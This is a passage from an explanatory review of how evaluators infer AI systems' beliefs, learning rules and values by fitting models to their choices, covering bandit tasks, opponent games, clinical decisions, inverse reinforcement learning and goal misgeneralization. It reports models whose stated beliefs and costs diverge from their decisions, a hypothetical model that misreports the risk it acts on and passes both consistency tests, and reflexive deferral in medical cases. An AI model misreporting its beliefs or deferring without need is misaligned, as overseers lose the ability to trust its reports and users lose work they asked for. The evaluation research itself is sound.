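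The model fitted better with two learning rates than with one. The estimated rates were 0.87 for outcomes better than expected and 0.10 for outcomes worse than expected. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that Claude almost completely revised its estimate after a win and largely ignored a loss. People had shown a milder form of the same pattern in an earlier study.

When the prompt also gave the outcome of the machine Claude had not chosen, the pattern reversed for that machine, and bad outcomes had more effect than good ones. When the prompt described someone else's plays, a single learning rate was enough to fit both good and bad outcomes. The researchers concluded that Claude learned more from outcomes that confirmed its own choices.

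A tendency to repeat choices can produce the same estimates. Suppose an agent expects 25 cents from each of two machines and has a learning rate of 0.3 for both wins and losses. A win raises its estimate for the machine it played by 7.5 cents, and a loss lowers it by the same amount. Suppose also that a difference of 7.5 cents changes the log odds of choosing a machine by 0.75, and that habit adds 0.65 to the log odds of the machine it played last. Its log odds of playing the same machine again are then 1.40 after a win and −0.10 after a loss. A model with the same choice rule but no habit can match both numbers only with a learning rate of 0.56 for wins and 0.04 for losses. The agent would look extremely optimistic even though it learns equally from both.

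A habit of repeating choices could also explain the results of the two variations. An agent that lowers its estimate of the machine it didn't choose becomes more likely to repeat its choice, so habit can look like this kind of learning. When someone else is playing, the agent has no choice of its own to repeat. The psychologist Kentaro Katahira raised this objection to similar findings in people. Stefano Palminteri later reanalysed human data with a repetition term in the model, and the asymmetry shrank but did not disappear.

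The results for Claude do not settle the question. Schubert and colleagues did not fit a model with a repetition term, and they acknowledged that some other process might explain the pattern. The four-button model has a repetition term but no separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes. To test the objection on a language model, an evaluator would need to include both features in one model and check on simulated data that their effects can be distinguished.

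Fits to trained networks give another reason to doubt that the two rates describe beliefs. The researchers trained small networks to play these games as well as possible, and the fits showed the same asymmetry. They took this as a sign that unequal learning is rational here. But a Bayesian player learns at the same rate from good and bad outcomes. If it starts by treating every win rate as equally likely and has seen two wins in four plays, either outcome of the next play moves its estimate by one seventh of the surprise. Its learning rate also falls as it gains experience, which a model with two fixed rates can't represent. If the trained networks come close to Bayesian play, their unequal rates probably reflect how they choose, or the limits of the fitted model, more than how they learn.

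### Games against an opponent

When the other side also learns, a player has to predict an opponent who may be predicting the player. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, published in August 2026, fitted models of this process to an inspection game. A worker chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, and the worker does best by working only when the employer inspects. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the worker over 150 rounds. The researchers compared three learning models, along with a fixed strategy that involves no learning:

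- Reinforcement learning tracks only which choice has paid off.
- Fictitious play tracks how often the employer inspects.
- Influence play also considers how the worker's own choices change what the employer expects.

Influence play fitted people and GPT-5 best. DeepSeek's chat model and GPT-4.1 seemed to use reinforcement learning. Both scored higher when prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing, and the best fit changed to fictitious play for DeepSeek and influence play for GPT-4.1.

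The fits do not show that the prompt moved both AI models from simple learning to reasoning about the opponent, because simulations from the reinforcement-learning fits did not resemble the real choices. DeepSeek worked in 1.4 percent of rounds and its simulated version in 66 percent, while GPT-4.1 worked in 4.8 percent and its simulated version in 59 percent. Both AI models had almost always shirked, which left little learning to describe, and the best-fitting model was only the best of a poor set.

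The fits with the new prompt reproduced behaviour better, but a good fit to influence play doesn't show that a system predicts well. Gemini 2.0 Flash with that prompt fitted influence play best, yet it predicted the employer's move correctly less often than a coin toss. For GPT-5, the simulated worker matched the real rate of working but changed its choice in 43 percent of rounds, compared with 53 percent in the real games.

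The researchers could also check whether individual parameters measured what they were supposed to, but only for people. People with a higher weight on influencing the employer switched more often and earned more. Copies of one language model with the same prompt differ so little that such comparisons are hard to interpret. This also limits the gambling-task fits, where the standard deviation of A was 0.126 across people and 0.0015 across runs of GPT-4o, so 120 runs are closer to one participant measured repeatedly than to a sample of 120.

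In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs of increasing sophistication, GPT-5 scored higher than people. Its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's fell slightly. GPT-5 had two advantages. Its prompt listed the last ten rounds, which people had to remember, and it faced only one opponent per run, while people met all three in turn. A model in which the player reasons to a set depth fitted GPT-5 best, and one in which the player keeps revising its view of the opponent fitted people best. But the second model explained GPT-5's choices just as well before the penalty for its extra parameters, so the fits are only weak evidence that GPT-5 and people used different strategies.

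### Updating over long games

All of these fits assume that a player's parameters stay fixed during a game. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found evidence against that assumption in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained linear formulas to read a hidden fact, such as the opponent's type, from each model's activations, and also asked the models directly, rather than inferring beliefs from choices. They then compared each change in belief with the change Bayes' rule required, using the correlation and slope described in the previous section.

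The correlation for beliefs read from activations fell below half its starting value by round 10 in simple two-player games. In a form of poker and a hidden-identity word game, it fell that far by the third turn. For Llama, the slope in the two-player games started near 1 and then fell, so it updated by about the right amount early on and by too little later. A single weight on the evidence, estimated from the whole game, would hide this change.

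Measurement error may explain part of the fall in correlation. When a belief is almost certain, a small error in measuring it is large on the log-odds scale. Misreading 99 percent as 98 changes the log odds by about 0.7, roughly as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.

The models also made poor use of their beliefs. In about 95 percent of the two-player games, a player that acted optimally on the beliefs read from a model's activations would have earned more than the model did. An evaluator who inferred beliefs from a model's choices alone could therefore mistake a failure to act on good beliefs for a failure to learn.

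Sobotka and colleagues also tested how easily they could read each of the opponent's past moves from Llama's activations. The first and most recent moves were the easiest to read, and those in the middle were the hardest. This does not show that the first and last moves influence Llama's choices most. If they do, the memory formula in the four-button model has the wrong shape, because it can favour early or late evidence but not both. A player that overweighted both could get a β near zero, the value for perfect memory.

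## Inferring what a system values from its choices

In most of the fits so far, the evaluator knew what the agent was supposed to want, such as naming the right cage, and used the agent's choices to estimate how it handled evidence. Sometimes the evaluator instead wants to know what a system values, such as how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one case of a disease. Inferring this from the system's choices requires knowing the beliefs behind them.

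### One diagnosis, two explanations

Suppose a medical AI system classifies a patient as diabetic. It may have estimated a high risk, or it may have estimated a low risk but weighted a missed case much more heavily than a false alarm. If a missed case is c times as bad as a false alarm, the system minimises its expected loss by classifying a patient as diabetic whenever its estimate of the risk is above 1 / (1 + c). That threshold is 50 percent when c is 1 and 10 percent when c is 9.

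Diagnoses alone can't distinguish between these explanations, just as choices couldn't distinguish a prior from a loss function in the cage task. A system with a c of 9 gives the same answers as one with a c of 1 if it always estimates the odds of disease to be one ninth as high. The difference matters to a developer who wants fewer false alarms, because correcting a system's risk estimates is different from changing how it weighs errors.

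Adding a third option, such as deferring to further tests, gives the evaluator more information about what the system values. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed case 5 and a deferral 0.4, the best policy is to answer yes when the risk is above 60 percent, answer no when it is below 8 percent, and defer in between. An evaluator who knows the system's risk estimates can infer the relative costs from these two thresholds.

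### Estimating the costs

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for language models. They described a patient and asked the model for the probability of a disease. They separately asked whether it could make a decision about the same patient, and what it would decide if it had to. If the model said it could not decide, they counted that as a deferral.

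If p is the stated probability, the expected costs of the three actions are:

- answering yes: (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive
- answering no: p × the cost of a false negative
- deferring: the cost of deferral

The fitted model is a logit, in which the chance of each action is proportional to exp(−expected cost / β), where β is the noise parameter. As with rewards and noise in the cage task, the choices determine only the ratios among the costs and β, so the researchers set β to 1 and reported the costs of a false negative and a deferral relative to the cost of a false positive.

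The patients came from four clinical domains. The researchers used hospital heart records for structural heart disease and a US health survey for diabetes. For fever and colic in children, they used probability models that a specialist had built. They tested GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, which all came out in 2025 and have since been superseded.

They then checked how often each model's decision minimised expected cost, given its stated probabilities. They did this with the fitted costs and with costs the models reported when asked, either for the disease in general or for the particular patient.

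| Model | Fitted costs | Reported costs, general | Reported costs, for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models were fairly consistent but could not accurately describe the costs they acted on. All of them reported a higher relative cost for false negatives than their decisions implied.

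The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers asked what the relative costs "should be", which is a question about good medical practice. A doctor could honestly say that a missed case should count ten times as much as a false alarm without always acting that way. The fitted costs also had an advantage, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they were then compared with. Even so, Llama's decisions matched its reported costs for the patient more often than its fitted costs in three of the four domains. In heart disease, 68.0 percent matched the reported costs and 49.5 percent matched the fitted costs. This can happen because maximum likelihood maximises the probability of the recorded choices, not the number of matches.

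A model can also score high on consistency by deferring almost every time, as models did in some conditions. The fit could represent this only as a deferral cost near zero. A program that always deferred, whatever the patient's symptoms, would score 100 percent. This may be why GPT-5 at minimal effort scored 98.6 percent in the diabetes cases with fitted costs but zero with either kind of reported cost. The prompt also asked whether the model *could* decide, and a model trained to be cautious about medical questions might answer no without weighing any costs.

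### Changing the costs and the probabilities

If fitted costs describe something real about a model, they should help predict what happens when a user asks it to adopt different costs. The researchers added specific costs to the prompt and fitted the costs again. The ratios usually moved towards the requested values, but a sizeable minority moved away, most often with DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 at minimal effort was most likely to fall short, Llama was most likely to overshoot, and GPT-5 at high effort was most likely to land near the target.

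They also predicted how much each request would improve the decisions, measured by the requested costs and the patients' true conditions. Ignoring deferral, suppose a model acts as if a false negative is twice as bad as a false positive, and the user asks it to treat a false negative as eight times as bad. Its threshold for saying yes should fall from 33 to 11 percent. A patient with a 15 percent risk should then get a yes instead of a no, which reduces the expected cost from 1.2 to 0.85. But if the model only moves to a ratio of 4, its threshold is 20 percent, so this patient still gets a no and the expected cost stays at 1.2.

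The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was 0.56 when the researchers assumed that the models would fully adopt the requested costs, and 0.91 when they used the costs the models had actually adopted. The lower figure is a better measure of how well the method forecasts, because the researchers could estimate the adopted costs only from decisions made after the request. The higher figure shows that the forecasts were off because the models' costs had not changed by the requested amount, although the models mostly acted as if their costs had changed and their beliefs had not.

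Correcting the models' beliefs had a less predictable effect. The researchers gave the models accurate probabilities for each patient and predicted the improvement by assuming that the costs would stay the same. This time the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26, so larger predicted gains were weakly associated with smaller actual ones. The models became more decisive once the prompt contained a probability, as if deferring now cost more. Using the new costs in the predictions raised the correlation to 0.75.

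The implied costs also shifted when the number in the prompt was the model's own earlier estimate. An ideal reasoner would not change its decisions when told its own belief. GPT-5 at high effort went from 74.6 percent consistent to 100 percent in this condition, so it could apply a threshold to a stated probability. Without that number, it may not have worked out a probability before deciding. Either way, the implied costs are not structural parameters, because they depend on whether the prompt mentions a probability. Evaluators should therefore estimate them with the kind of prompt the system will receive in use.

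### Testing whether stated beliefs guide decisions

The cost estimates rely on the model acting on its stated probabilities. Random errors in those probabilities seem to have little effect on the estimates. Adding noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10 percent on average changed the typical cost ratio for the basic prompt by at most 2.5 percent, and averaging five separate answers for each patient changed it by less than 2 percent.

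Systematic errors are more of a concern. Mentioning the consequences of errors should not affect a patient's estimated risk, but it moved Llama's stated probabilities by about 22 percentage points, compared with 10 when the researchers repeated the question. For GPT-5 at high effort, the figures were 11 and 9.

A companion paper, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), develops two tests that don't require the evaluator to know what the model values. Both apply to any agent that tends to choose actions with higher expected value, even if it chooses somewhat randomly.

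One test checks whether the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the outcome. Suppose a model gives a group of patients the same 30 percent risk of a disease. If those it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than those it clears, its decisions must have used information that the stated probability left out. The other test checks whether decisions follow the stated probability. As that probability rises, choices should shift towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill.

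The researchers ran both tests on the same 16 combinations of four domains and four model settings. All 16 failed the test for missing information, though often by a small amount. Knowing a model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 at high effort, 6 percent for GPT-5 at minimal effort and 15 percent for Llama. On the other test, nine combinations clearly moved in the right direction, six were compatible with that direction, and only Llama's decisions about fever clearly went against it. The stronger models' stated probabilities are therefore useful but incomplete evidence of what those models act on.

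A model can pass both tests and still misreport its beliefs. Suppose it diagnoses a disease whenever it puts the risk above 40 percent, which implies that a false negative is 1.5 times as bad as a false positive, but it always reports half the risk it acts on. It will seem to start diagnosing at 20 percent, and the evaluator will estimate a ratio of 4. Neither test detects the problem, because the reported risk still rises and falls with the real one and carries the same information. The logit also fits equally well with either ratio when the only choices are yes and no. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out deliberate deception by a sophisticated model.

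Another test was whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, if half of a group of patients have jaundice, the risk for the whole group should be midway between the risks for those with and without it. The models broke this rule more than a simple statistical predictor did. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this one, since an agent can act faithfully on beliefs that are inconsistent with each other.

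### Many rewards for one behaviour

The clinical study estimated two ratios from single decisions. In a longer task, the evaluator may have to infer an entire reward function, which assigns a value to every step the agent could take. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it infers the reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a given reward to find good behaviour.

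*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), an early paper on the problem, describes the full set of rewards for which a given behaviour is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every action is then equally good. More observations of the same behaviour cannot narrow the set. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the method therefore needs additional criteria to pick one reward. One such criterion is to choose the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

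Some of the ambiguity is harmless while conditions stay the same. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning it values a reward one step away at 90 percent of an immediate one. If it gets a bonus of 900 for entering a corridor and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it on the next step, the two cancel, because at the moment of entry the penalty is worth 0.9 × 1,000, or 900. The agent behaves the same with or without them, so an observer can't tell whether they exist.

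Other rewards in the set matter once the environment changes, as with the agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Watching an agent in more environments can remove much of the ambiguity about which reward it has, provided it always acts optimally for that reward.

### Separating goals from irrationality

People and AI systems often don't act optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer about an agent's preferences without assuming that it acts optimally. They modelled a person as a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. A doctor who keeps missing a disease might care about patients but be bad at diagnosis, or might be good at diagnosis and want patients to go untreated. With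 no restriction on the planner, any reward is compatible with any behaviour, so an observer couldn't infer the reward even by knowing what the person would do in every situation.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that some absurd explanations are very simple:

- The person values nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
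- The person values doing exactly what they do, and the planner maximises that reward at each step.
- The person values *not* doing what they do, and the planner minimises that reward.

Each of these needs only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation gives another explanation of about the same length, in which the person has the opposite goals and always fails to pursue them. Similarly, reversing the signs of β and all the costs in the clinical logit leaves the probability of every action unchanged. By setting β to 1, the researchers assumed that a model tends to avoid what it regards as costly.

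Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation must be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. For instance, people will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, so the explanation would have to include how much more they will pay for chocolate and for wine.

This part of the argument, which they present as a conjecture, is less convincing. If someone's behaviour really comes from pursuing goals imperfectly, a sensible explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to describe that behaviour. The same reasoning may also lead to false conclusions in other fields. A physicist could describe the universe as an empty starting state plus a law that lists everything that will ever happen, but nobody concludes from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

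The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss because it remains a problem even if the sensible one is short. Its two minus signs cancel out, but they still matter because an assistant that took the reversed reward as its goal would work against the person it was meant to help.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply them. They don't think the task is hopeless, because people often agree about each other's motives and so must share many of these assumptions.

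### When the assumed rationality is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied mathematically how accurate such assumptions need to be when the observer has unlimited data. If the observer assumes that the agent always acts optimally, no departure from that assumption is safe. It is safer to assume that the agent follows a logit rule based on the long-run value of each action. The best actions under the inferred reward are then the right ones, as long as the real agent takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. For the inferred reward to rank every possible course of behaviour correctly, the observer can be wrong only about how noisy the agent's choices are.

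With any of the standard models, a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions affect the environment could make the inferred reward wrong. This result counted an inferred reward as correct only if it exactly matched the true one, and the researchers expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measured the size of the errors and found no such guarantee. An arbitrarily small mistake in the discount factor can lead to an error of about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all behaviour identically and 1 means that they rank it in opposite ways.

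In the corridor example, an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can't rule out the bonus of 900 and the penalty of 1,000. If the agent's discount factor is really 0.89, the penalty is worth only 890 at the moment of entry, so each trip through the corridor earns 10 under the inferred reward. If the bonus and penalty are 100 times as large, each trip earns 1,000, which could outweigh everything the agent actually cares about.

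Small errors in the observed behaviour can cause the same trouble. Suppose one agent very slightly prefers tea to coffee and another very slightly prefers coffee. Under a logit rule, the first might choose tea 50.25 percent of the time and the second 49.75 percent. A small mistake in measuring these rates, or in the assumed rule, could reverse the inferred preference. The reversal would hardly matter to either agent, but it could matter a great deal if a powerful system pursued the inferred preference as far as it could.

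These theorems describe the worst case, so they show that some rewards lead to large errors, not that most do. Skalse and Abate suggest considering fewer rewards, as long as the true one is still included, and combining behavioural data with other kinds. Better psychology would help too, though *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no model of behaviour will ever be completely accurate.

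The clinical study is much less exposed to these problems. It involves single decisions, so there is no discount factor to get wrong, and it estimates only three costs, so nothing like the corridor's hidden bonus can arise. Small errors in the assumptions also have small effects. For example, if a model switches at a risk of 22 percent but its reported risk is 20 percent, the estimated ratio of false-negative to false-positive cost is 4 instead of about 3.5.

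Using only three costs assumes that a missed case is equally bad for every patient with a given disease. But a model might reasonably treat a missed heart condition as worse in a patient of 30 than in one of 85. The fit would then give an average ratio and treat the remaining differences as noise. An evaluator could check for this by estimating the ratio separately for each age group.

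## Using fitted parameters to predict failures under new conditions

An evaluator can use a fitted parameter to predict a failure that isn't apparent from the system's score, but only if the trials contain the right information. Trials can easily lack it, as the cage task shows.

### A perfect score with equal priors

Suppose the device is equally likely to pick either cage on every trial. The prior-blind agent then always makes the same choice as the ideal reasoner, and both are right 66.8 percent of the time. If the chance that the device picks cage A later falls to one in ten, the agent is right 65.9 percent of the time and the ideal reasoner 90 percent, which is the gap described in the first section.

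Choices made under equal priors can't be used to predict how an agent will behave when the priors differ. The structural logit of Mu and colleagues multiplies b2, the weight on the prior, by the log prior odds, which are zero when the priors are equal. Every value of b2 therefore gives the recorded choices the same probability. An evaluator who checks whether the data determine b2 will find that they don't, and will know to vary the priors next. Without that check, the evaluator may report whatever value the optimiser started from, and if that was 1, the agent will look ideal.

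Trials with priors of 0.4 and 0.6 supply the missing information. The agent disagrees with the ideal reasoner on about 26 percent of them, those with four Ns at the lower prior and three Ns at the higher one. In these cases the two answers are almost equally likely to be right, so the agent still wins 66.8 percent of the time overall, compared with 67.6 percent for the ideal reasoner. An evaluator who looked only at the win rate would need about 15,000 trials for the expected shortfall to reach two standard errors.

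A fit needs far fewer trials. If the agent has a σ of 0.2, about 200 of these trials are enough to place b2 within roughly 0.4 of zero. With b2 at zero, the model predicts that the agent is right 62 percent of the time when the prior is one in ten. Even with b2 at 0.4, it predicts only 80 percent, compared with 88 percent for a noisy Bayesian.

An agent that never makes random errors is harder to assess, because its choices at priors of 0.4 and 0.6 show only that the ratio of b2 to b1 is below about 0.84. An agent with a ratio of 0.8 would make the same choices on these trials and would choose perfectly at a prior of 0.1. Adding trials with priors of 0.2 and 0.8 lowers the upper limit on the ratio to about 0.25, and the predicted win rate at a prior of 0.1 is then at most 84 percent.

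Once the evaluator knows that b2 is close to zero, they can use the same estimate to predict performance at any prior. The table shows the predictions for an agent that makes no random errors.

| Chance of cage A | Ideal reasoner | Prior-blind agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 40% | 67.5% | 66.6% |
| 30% | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| 20% | 80.5% | 66.1% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 65.9% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 65.6% |

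### What a forecast depends on

These predictions will be right only if the trials carry information about b2, the logit describes the agent's choices under both the old and the new priors, and b2 stays the same when the prior changes.

The evaluator can check the first condition in advance by simulating the experiment, but the other two are harder to check. Suppose an agent ignores the prior unless it favours one cage by more than 4 to 1. A model fitted at priors of 0.4 and 0.6 would correctly show that the agent ignores the prior. But its forecast for a prior of one in ten would be wrong, because the agent would start using the prior there and do much better than predicted. A parameter can also change even if the model's form still holds, as may have happened when the Wisconsin students went from six balls to seven.

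Data from the original setting can't rule out either problem. An evaluator can reduce the risk by testing the forecast at an intermediate prior, such as 0.2, before relying on it at 0.01.

### Networks that memorise their training tasks

Small transformers are a useful test of these conditions because researchers can calculate the ideal for them exactly. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict an output from examples in the prompt. Each input was a list of eight numbers, and the output was their weighted sum plus noise. A task was one set of eight weights, and each network trained on a limited number of tasks.

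The researchers compared the networks with two ideal reasoners, which work like the memorising and generalising predictors for the urns. Here the memorising rule averages the weights of the training tasks, giving more influence to tasks that fit the examples better. The generalising rule is ridge regression, which allows any weights drawn from a normal distribution.

A simpler case with one input number shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks have slopes of 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and a new task has a slope of 2. The ridge estimate of the slope is:

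sum of (input × output) / (sum of input² + 0.25)

After ten examples with an input of 1 and an output of 2, ridge regression estimates a slope of 20/10.25, or 1.95. The memorising rule estimates 1.00, and more examples won't raise that estimate, because no average of 1 and −1 can exceed 1.

Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising rule. They were about as accurate as possible on fresh examples of their training tasks, but much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. Networks trained on many more tasks came close to ridge regression on both. The main network had a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training data from the same tasks moved the network towards the memorising rule, and above it, more data moved it towards ridge regression.

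The low-diversity networks' accuracy on the training tasks did not reveal that they would fail on new ones. But unlike the equal-prior trials, the training tasks could be used to tell which rule a network was using. In the simple case, after one example with an input and output of 1, the memorising rule gives a slope estimate of 1.00 and ridge regression gives 0.80. An evaluator who compared a network's predictions with those of both rules could have recognised that it was using the memorising rule and calculated its errors on new tasks in advance. Telling the rules apart gets harder as the number of training tasks grows, because their predictions converge.

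In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) followed networks with 2.65 million parameters through training. With between 16 and 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the network moved to the memorising rule. This move lowers the error on the training tasks, so a developer watching only that error would have seen an improvement while the network got worse at new tasks.

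The networks' answers to a training task they all shared already showed signs of the change. Carroll and colleagues looked for the main ways these answers varied across networks and over training. The second most important correlated with the difference between the two rules and with the error on new tasks. They found these correlations afterwards and did not use them to forecast. They caution that the networks may not follow either rule on every kind of input.

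The model that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to similar networks does forecast when the change will happen. Memorising takes over when the log odds between the two strategies reach zero, and solving their equation for the amount of training gives:

N* = [log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, doubling the difference in complexity makes the change happen four times as late. The predicted times mostly matched the observed ones, but the last two did not. The researchers also found that networks trained on many tasks kept moving slowly towards memorising, whereas Raventós and colleagues had reported that such networks only got closer to ridge regression. Good performance on new tasks may therefore not survive further training, though the researchers did not test this directly.

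The choice of ideals matters too. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses four ideals for sequences in which each item depends on the one before. Two memorise and two generalise, and within each kind, one counts single items and the other counts pairs. Early in training, nearly all the networks were closest to the generalising ideal that counts single items. An evaluator who had included only the two ideals that count pairs would have had no correct label for that stage.

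### Accurate orbits and the wrong force law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

To test whether the network had learned Newton's laws, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet. For orbits in our own solar system, they gave it 1 percent of the true forces as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and looked for the law its predictions implied, using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square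 of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a predictor that used the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

The network's accuracy on orbits therefore hid its failure to generalise to forces. The five formulas are weaker evidence that it used five different laws, because a search on inaccurate predictions may produce a strange formula for each sample even if they all came from the same rule. The control shows only that the search works when the predictions are accurate. The researchers claim only that the network extrapolates *as if* it had a separate law for each sample.

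Orbit prediction doesn't require a force law anyway. Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them, so a network could fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue the curve. A network using Newton's laws would need only the last two positions:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration points towards the sun and depends on the current distance from it.

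Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that they could push a transformer towards either method. They first traced part of the earlier failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had represented positions. Dividing each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens hid from the network which positions were close together. They replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers, added noise to the past positions during training, and varied how many of these positions the network could see. They then tried to read different quantities from its activations with linear formulas:

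| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that could see 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so an evaluator who ranked the two by accuracy would have preferred the one with the poorer representation of force. The difference could matter if a collision knocked a planet into a new orbit. Newton's method would need only two positions after the collision, but a rule that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would keep mixing the old orbit with the new one. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

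Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy and understanding in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks nearly always chose legal moves, but when a network had to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Training to predict the next move does little to make a network distinguish two boards that allow the same moves.

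One measure of a network is how well it generalises from small artificial datasets based on the game board. Across several network types, this measure correlated strongly with performance on new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces. This is encouraging for forecasting, but the two settings were quite similar, because both involved retraining the networks to predict facts about the board.

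### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent gets past obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents usually ignored it and went to the end of the level.

Fitting a reward to the agents' behaviour on the training levels could not have revealed this. An agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach the end take the same path, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for each level and stays 1 however many levels are combined. If the evaluator's model included both rewards, the fit would at least show that their weights were undetermined, but if it included only the coin, the fit would look excellent and the evaluator would infer the wrong goal. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposes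 dealing with unidentified rewards by learning from a sequence of different tasks.

In another of the 2021 experiments, the training levels would have been more informative. An agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. On the training levels, an agent that valued only chests would sometimes open a nearby chest before fetching a distant key, while one that valued keys for themselves might fetch the key first. With enough of these choices, we could fit how much the agent valued keys and chests, and use those values to predict that it would collect useless keys.

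Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also pursue it elsewhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, an agent learned the right goal by continuing to train on the test levels without reward information.

Even after moving the coin, researchers could not tell whether the agent's goal was to go right or to reach the wall at the end. To find out, they made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. A forecast based on the agent's value estimates would have been wrong, because the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, while the part that chooses actions kept moving the agent right.

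### Predicting goals from training histories

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to forecasting this kind of failure from fitted parameters. They trained 298 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, some on one goal and others on two goals in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

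The model gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. During training, the values change until the goal object reaches a target value. Other parameters, shared by all the agents, control how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.

Suppose the target is 4, the values of all features start at zero and change at the same rate, and the agent trains first on red crosses and then on black crosses. In the first stage, red and cross each rise to 2. A black cross is then worth 2 because of its shape, so in the second stage black and cross each need to rise by only 1. The agent ends with values of 2 for red, 3 for cross and 1 for black. It has learned to pursue black crosses, but it would favour a red cross, worth 5, over a black one, worth 4. Training in the opposite order would reverse this preference. Earlier goals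 similarly persisted in the real agents, and features they had already learned to value limited what they learned about new ones.

Brown and Young fitted the shared parameters to agents trained on one goal and predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. They also fitted the parameters to agents trained without distracting objects and predicted the preferences of agents trained with such objects. In both tests, their model predicted better than the alternatives, including one that considered only the latest goal. A version of the model that ignored the order of training did almost as well.

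The parameters may not carry over to other environments. Shape influenced these agents more than colour did. In the 2021 study, however, an agent trained to find a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Brown and Young also used only one type of network, one training algorithm and one run per training history.

At least three other studies have tested predictions from fitted parameters under new conditions. Mu and colleagues predicted choices in a new version of the cage task, Wurgaft and colleagues predicted networks' outputs after different training, and Yamin and colleagues predicted how clinical decisions would respond to new costs. None of the four studies started with a language model that scored well, used a fit to predict a specific failure, and then confirmed that failure in a later test.

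### When a direct test is cheaper

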